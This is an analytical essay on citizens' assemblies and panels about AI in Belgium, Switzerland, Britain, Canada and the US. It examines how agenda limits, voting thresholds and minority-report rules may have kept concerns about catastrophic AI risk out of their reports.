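Petit and Oleart criticise the division into themes for encouraging members to think in silos. This criticism applies well to catastrophic risk, because one argument for expecting a catastrophe is that countries and companies competing for an advantage will neglect safety. To make this argument, members would have to connect the discussion of Europe's competitiveness with the discussion of security. As a precaution against silos, the organisers rotated members between groups and had them examine each theme in light of six broader concerns that the members had defined, including ethics and well-being.

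The Swiss members reduced eight clusters to five issues, and uncontrolled AI may have dropped out at that point or earlier. The evidence from Belgium is just as incomplete. The organisers recorded some discussions to test whether AI could summarise them. They found that the summaries largely matched the facilitators' notes but sometimes lacked specific details, so a summary might have left out a single remark about extinction. The organisers did not keep the recordings after the test.

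### Voting on whole messages

At the end of the third weekend, the members voted on whether to include each key message in the report. They approved all nine almost unanimously. The few recorded objections concern the economy, the environment and human oversight, not catastrophe. No proposal about catastrophe reached the vote, so the vote didn't remove the subject.

Minority concerns can also survive a vote on long messages more easily than a vote on separate recommendations. Each message covered a page or more. A sentence about AI escaping human control could have gone into the message on global agreements, and the other members would have had to reject the whole message or ask for a change to remove it. In Snohomish County, the same sentence would have needed its own recommendation and its own majority.

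But people may drop an idea well before the vote because they expect it to fail. Pop Stefanija and Heyman encouraged different perspectives in their jury, but they think its focus on reaching consensus still narrowed the discussion. Someone who knows the group must agree by Sunday afternoon has good reason not to raise a divisive subject that morning.

Organisers sometimes also limit how many proposals an assembly can make. Pfeffer (2024), in *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies. Trade-offs and guiding principles*, describes a German assembly on nutrition whose organisers allowed no more than nine, to make members discuss their priorities. National climate assemblies have often had no such limit, and some have produced a hundred or more proposals. A minority concern has a much better chance of getting onto a long list, but it may have less effect there, because a government can ignore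 one awkward proposal in a hundred more easily than one in ten.

### Proposals that someone can carry out

Many organisers want recommendations that the commissioning authority has the power to adopt. Pfeffer interviewed 14 people who had organised, commissioned, studied or advised climate assemblies, and they disagreed about whether to limit the agenda to matters within the authority's power. Some favoured the limit because authorities tend to discard everything else. Others replied that environmental problems cross borders, and that the limit prevents members from discussing deeper changes.

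The same disagreement applies to AI. A small country or a county can't stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous system, so a strict feasibility rule would exclude most proposals for preventing a catastrophe.

A weaker rule would let an assembly ask its own government to press others to act. Members of the French climate assembly asked their government to lobby for changes at the European level, and the government responded by reporting on the state of negotiations. The result was modest, but it shows that an assembly can address a problem its government can't solve alone.

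The Belgian panel was under little pressure to make feasible proposals. According to *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Missions Publiques, one of the firms that ran the panel, members produced a vision of what is and isn't desirable rather than a list of recommendations. They could even include unfinished ideas. Their message on the economic system carries a disclaimer that they had not fully developed their vision, but they included it because they took the subject very seriously. Members who took extinction equally seriously could have included an unfinished message about it too.

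The panel could also have raised the danger of AI escaping human control when it asked the European Union to take the lead on global agreements about AI. It named the agreements on nuclear weapons, landmines and the climate as precedents. Members then listed three areas that the AI agreements should cover: ethics, which included the use of AI in armed conflict, the climate impact of AI, and social justice. They didn't ask for a treaty to keep AI under human control. This is the best evidence from the Belgian panel that the process was not the main reason they left the danger out. It suggests that the members who drafted the message either didn't think of it or gave it low priority.

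### The charge of citizenwashing

Petit and Oleart accuse the organisers of "citizenwashing", which means making the public appear to have influenced a decision without seriously considering its views. They argue that the organisers' choice of questions and experts led members towards policies the EU had already adopted, such as more investment in AI, and that technology companies had lobbied heavily for those policies. They accept that citizens may sincerely agree with existing policy, but object that the panel then lent it democratic legitimacy.

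The treatment of speakers and the interrupted question support the charge better than the content of the report does. Petit and Oleart describe the report's economic proposals as dominated by private investment, low taxation and partnerships with business, but members also suggested a tax on robots and called a universal basic income a valid option. A press text carried by Press Club concluded that there was still some distance between citizens' concerns and the EU's AI Act, particularly on deepfakes and the environment. Organisers who wanted the panel to endorse the law would be unlikely to announce that conclusion.

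The best general defence of these limits is that any workable discussion needs them. Members with a narrower agenda have more time to develop each proposal, understand its consequences and justify it. Pfeffer cites earlier research that more open processes tend to produce vaguer results and are less likely to yield practical solutions. Sixty people could not have examined every aspect of AI in six days, and they admit in their report that they had no time to discuss human oversight in more than two sectors. Petit and Oleart, discussing a similar European panel on virtual worlds, concede that some narrowing is inevitable.

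This is a good reason to have limits, but it doesn't justify every limit. An organiser can restrict the number of proposals, as the German assembly on nutrition did, without deciding their topics. Choosing new experts because members have become too critical is much harder to defend, since it neither saves time nor makes proposals more precise.

Even if the charge is fair, it doesn't explain well why the panel didn't mention catastrophe. The heads of several AI companies have publicly warned of extinction, so a panel that followed the industry's lead wouldn't necessarily avoid the subject. The experts who Petit and Oleart said were missing would have spoken about data rights, working conditions and corporate power. Inviting them would have made the panel more balanced, but members might well have listed more everyday harms and still not mentioned catastrophe.

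## Minority reports and other records of dissent

The published accounts of the main panels on AI mention no minority reports, which would be the obvious place to look for a concern about catastrophic AI risk that the majority didn't adopt. The closest thing to one is in the Belgian panel's report, which prints members' reasons for abstaining or voting against a message. None of those reasons concerns catastrophe or halting AI.

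### Rules and thresholds

The newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian organisation that runs citizens' juries of about 30 to 40 people, treats voting as a last resort. Carson and Schecter (2019), in *The Role of Voting in Citizens' Juries*, advise facilitators to ask objectors what would have to change about a statement for them to support it. In the foundation's experience, a group that looks evenly split can often reach 90–100% support this way. If it can't, the facilitators check whether 80% of the group supports the statement, and Carson and Schecter strongly encourage minority reports.

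According to newDemocracy's *What is a Citizens' Jury?*, a jury's report can include minority views because it should reflect the view of the room as accurately as possible. Neither document restricts who may write a minority report or sets a minimum number of authors, so a single juror could presumably write one.

Under the 80% rule, a recommendation needs 32 votes in a jury of forty, so up to eight jurors can oppose one that passes. Rewording can hide more disagreement than that. A juror who wants companies to stop building advanced AI might settle for a sentence about strict regulation. The jury would then be unanimous, and readers of its report would not know that she had wanted companies to stop.

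Canada's youth assembly on AI set a higher threshold. Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues report in *Gen(Z)AI* that 100 people aged 17 to 23 met in four cities and made 17 recommendations, each with at least 90% support. If all of them voted, up to ten could have opposed each recommendation.

*The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) notes that supermajorities are also a common justification for letting a small group stand in for the public. Assuming that members don't influence each other, a random group of forty would give a proposal at least 32 votes less than once in 10,000 tries if half the population supported it, and only about 2% of the time if 63% did. A high threshold therefore makes the approved recommendations more trustworthy, but it also makes a proposal's absence weaker evidence that the public didn't support it.

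The way dissent is recorded also varies with the format. In a consensus conference, which Danish organisers developed in the 1980s, a small lay panel typically writes one shared document, so any disagreement tends to appear as a passage within it. Larger assemblies rely more on votes, which show how many people objected but not the reasons a minority report would give. Carson and Schecter consider voting sensible in groups of more than fifty, preferably after small groups have looked for common ground. Petit and Oleart describe how the 150 members of the European Commission's panel on virtual worlds voted to show how strongly they supported each of their 23 recommendations.

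The *Draft citizens' assembly standards for comment* call for both a minority report "where relevant" and ways for individuals to express a view, such as votes, sticky notes and postcards.

These rules mostly cover disagreement over existing proposals. A member who worries about extinction may agree with every recommendation on jobs and privacy and object only that the list is incomplete. Because the group still agrees on the recommendations, a facilitator who offers minority reports only when it can't agree will never offer her one. To record that kind of dissent, organisers have to ask members what is missing.

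### A minority report on nuclear waste

In 2016 a citizens' jury of 350 people considered under what circumstances, "if any", South Australia could store and dispose of other countries' nuclear waste. They met for six days over three weekends and heard from more than 100 witnesses. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* reports that two-thirds opposed the idea under any circumstances, while a third supported pursuing it under conditions set out in the jury's report.

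Neither side had 80% support. The jury published the split, so the third who lost could explain their position in the main report. A minority report raised a different objection, that the organisers had announced the question before asking for volunteers and so might have attracted people with strong views. The press reported this, which suggests that a minority report can reach outsiders even when it doesn't change the result. The same objection applies to the Swiss assembly on AI, whose members volunteered after answering a questionnaire about it.

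In the jury, lay participants also recommended that a government not go ahead with a technology at all, which the words "if any" allowed them to do. The Belgian panel's questions did not offer that option to a member who wanted to halt AI.

### Dissent in deliberations on AI

The Belgian members could explain their reasons before they voted on each key message. The report of the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union gives no vote tallies but describes the objections in some detail.

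Three members commented on the economic message. One wondered whether it was too early to include it, another more or less agreed because the panel knew too little, and a third thought politicians should inform citizens better about such matters. On the environment, one member objected that making polluters pay would be hard to implement and would mainly punish research. Another asked why the panel would penalise AI for its energy use but not other communication technologies. One member agreed with the content on human oversight but abstained because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate.

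None of the dissenters wanted the panel to take a harder line on AI, and the two who commented on the environment thought the panel was already too hard on it. This is fairly good evidence that no sizeable group felt strongly that the report should mention extinction. Members could also propose additions on the last morning, and the organisers either worked their comments into the text or added them at the end.

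The evidence has limits. Members explained their votes in front of the whole panel, which would discourage anyone who feared sounding foolish. Carson and Schecter recommend secret ballots partly to avoid this kind of pressure. Members also voted only on whether to include messages the panel had already written, so anyone who wanted a tenth message couldn't show it by voting. Three of the sixty members dropped out during the process, for reasons the report doesn't give, and so couldn't vote against the panel's conclusions.

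The report does include an individual statement, the poem about TNT and the atom. The members approved the introduction that contains it, so they were evidently willing to publish an alarming remark. However, the poem is an appeal to leaders to make the right choices, not to halt AI.

The Swiss assembly left much less to examine. The EPFL AI Center says that members voted on competing proposals, but its report doesn't give tallies, list the proposals that lost, or describe any procedure for a minority report. Each group had to write down arguments for the five issues it considered most important, and those notes would probably show why the assembly set one issue aside.

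The People's Panel on AI in Britain presented its seven recommendations jointly, without vote counts. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023), the plan was for members to produce a single public report with their verdict. Besides the request for safety systems against AI as a weapon of mass destruction, the panel's review contains a hint of more basic doubts. Davies lists, among the things members were glad to hear during the week, "that not everyone thinks this is a good idea". "This" presumably means AI, though the remark is too brief to be sure. Members may also have been glad to hear the objection without sharing it or wanting to halt development.

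Forty randomly selected Americans met by videoconference for eight days in the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) reports that most wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to decide who is accountable when AI causes harm. Some members must have disagreed or been undecided, but the article doesn't give their reasons. Despite the assembly's name, the experts spoke about systems that use search histories, health records, images of faces and administrative data. The article mentions discrimination, wrong diagnoses and privacy, but not extinction or loss of control.

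The table covers five panels and what their organisers, or researchers who attended, have published.

| Process | Published dissent | Other published records | On catastrophe or halting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian panel, 2024 | Reasons for abstentions and votes against | Surveys before and after; an article by two observers | A poem that compares AI to TNT |
| EPFL assembly, 2025 | None | Exit survey | Nothing stronger than limits on autonomous decisions |
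| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | None | Bulletins; a findings report based on flip charts and transcripts | A request for safety systems against AI as a weapon of mass destruction |
| Canadian youth assembly | None in the summary | Separate reports on chatbots, privacy and age checks | None in the summary |
| US Public Assembly, 2023 | Majority views only | A participant's reflection | None in Zhang's article |

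The Canadian summary and Zhang's article are both short, so the lack of a minority view in either means little.

Online consultations can publish dissent more easily, because the software counts every vote. The platform Make.org ran one in late 2024. Its results page, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), shows that 41% supported and 26% opposed a proposal that AI must help change the lives of homeless people. If somebody proposed halting AI, the same format would show how many people supported it, though a question about the public good is unlikely to prompt that proposal.

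The clearest objections to developing or using AI at all come from less formal records. In the 2023 online survey, moderators rejected a statement against "dabbling" in AI, which survives only because the organisers quoted it as an example. A juror in Brussels complained in a questionnaire that nobody had debated whether AI was necessary. Neither mentions catastrophe, but both show that an objection left out of the output can still survive in other records.

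### Where a dropped concern can survive

Transcripts would be the best record, but organisers rarely publish them. The transcript of Project Save the World's discussion is an exception. In the Swiss assembly, the members agreed to keep group discussions confidential.

The Belgian organisers briefly had transcripts of some discussions, each about 15 pages long, from a test of AI summaries. They considered the test a success, although some laptop recordings were too poor to use. Petit and Oleart, however, call the transcription unsuccessful. The organisers didn't keep the transcripts, so nobody can now search them for a mention of extinction.

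**Notes from individuals and tables** are the closest record of what people raised before the group chose its themes. On the first weekend, the Belgian organisers collected each member's answers about what was important and what they wanted to know. The panel's report doesn't reproduce those answers. If they still exist, someone could remove the names and count how many members mentioned AI escaping human control.

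The British organisers published more. Their lead facilitator called the recommendations the tip of the iceberg, and her team typed up flip charts and transcribed sessions for a findings report, as Davies explains. The report quotes members and includes the limits they wanted to set on AI. It is still a secondary record, because the facilitators chose which remarks to use. The concerns it includes were certainly present, but it may omit others that seemed unimportant to the people typing up the notes.

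**Questions to speakers** can reveal doubts that nobody would turn into a recommendation. In the last working session of the virtual worlds panel, a member asked what the metaverse was, although the panel had already met in a virtual world. A reader would not learn of that confusion from the panel's 23 recommendations. The Belgian members also prepared questions for AI experts on their first day. A list of those questions would be worth publishing, because a member might ask an expert "Could we switch it off?" without ever proposing a policy about it.

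Exit surveys are easier to find, but they usually report averages, which can hide a small group of very worried people. At the end, the Belgian members' average worry about the development of AI was 2.8 out of 5. If all 57 remaining members answered, ten could have chosen the maximum while the other 47 averaged 2.3. The Swiss members' average satisfaction with the final report was 10.4 out of 11, and nobody gave a negative rating. Serious unhappiness with the report is therefore unlikely, but members may still have wished it covered another subject.

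**Observers' notes** are useful because the organisers don't control them. Petit and Oleart recorded the interrupted comment about AI in the war in Gaza, which is missing from the panel's own report. They took extensive notes, interviewed organisers and talked informally with members. They also found that similar arguments came up in the French-speaking and Dutch-speaking groups. But their case was about technology companies, so they would have had little reason to report a passing remark about extinction, and their notes are not public.

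### What a missing minority report shows

How much the lack of a minority report shows depends on whether an objector would have written one. Let *p* be the chance, before looking at the output, that at least one member objected to leaving catastrophe out, and let *r* be the chance that such an objection would have produced a minority report. If there is no minority report, the chance that somebody objected becomes

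*p × (1 − r) / (1 − p × r)*

Suppose that *p* is 50%. If the organisers allowed no minority reports, *r* is zero and the answer stays at 50%, so the absence of a report is no evidence. If members could have improvised a report but had only a 5% chance of doing so, the answer falls to about 49%.

Now suppose the organisers asked every member whether they wanted to add a dissenting statement. If four members objected and each independently had a 20% chance of accepting, *r* would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If nobody added a statement, the chance that anyone had objected would then fall from 50% to about 29%. That is a substantial drop, but some members could still have objected and declined because they were tired, shy or in a hurry to leave.

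For the Swiss and British panels, *r* is close to zero. The Belgian panel is in between, since members could explain their votes and propose additions but do not seem to have been offered a separate minority report. In all three cases the calculation covers only objections to the final text, so it would not count a member who privately fears an AI catastrophe but does not object that the text leaves it out.
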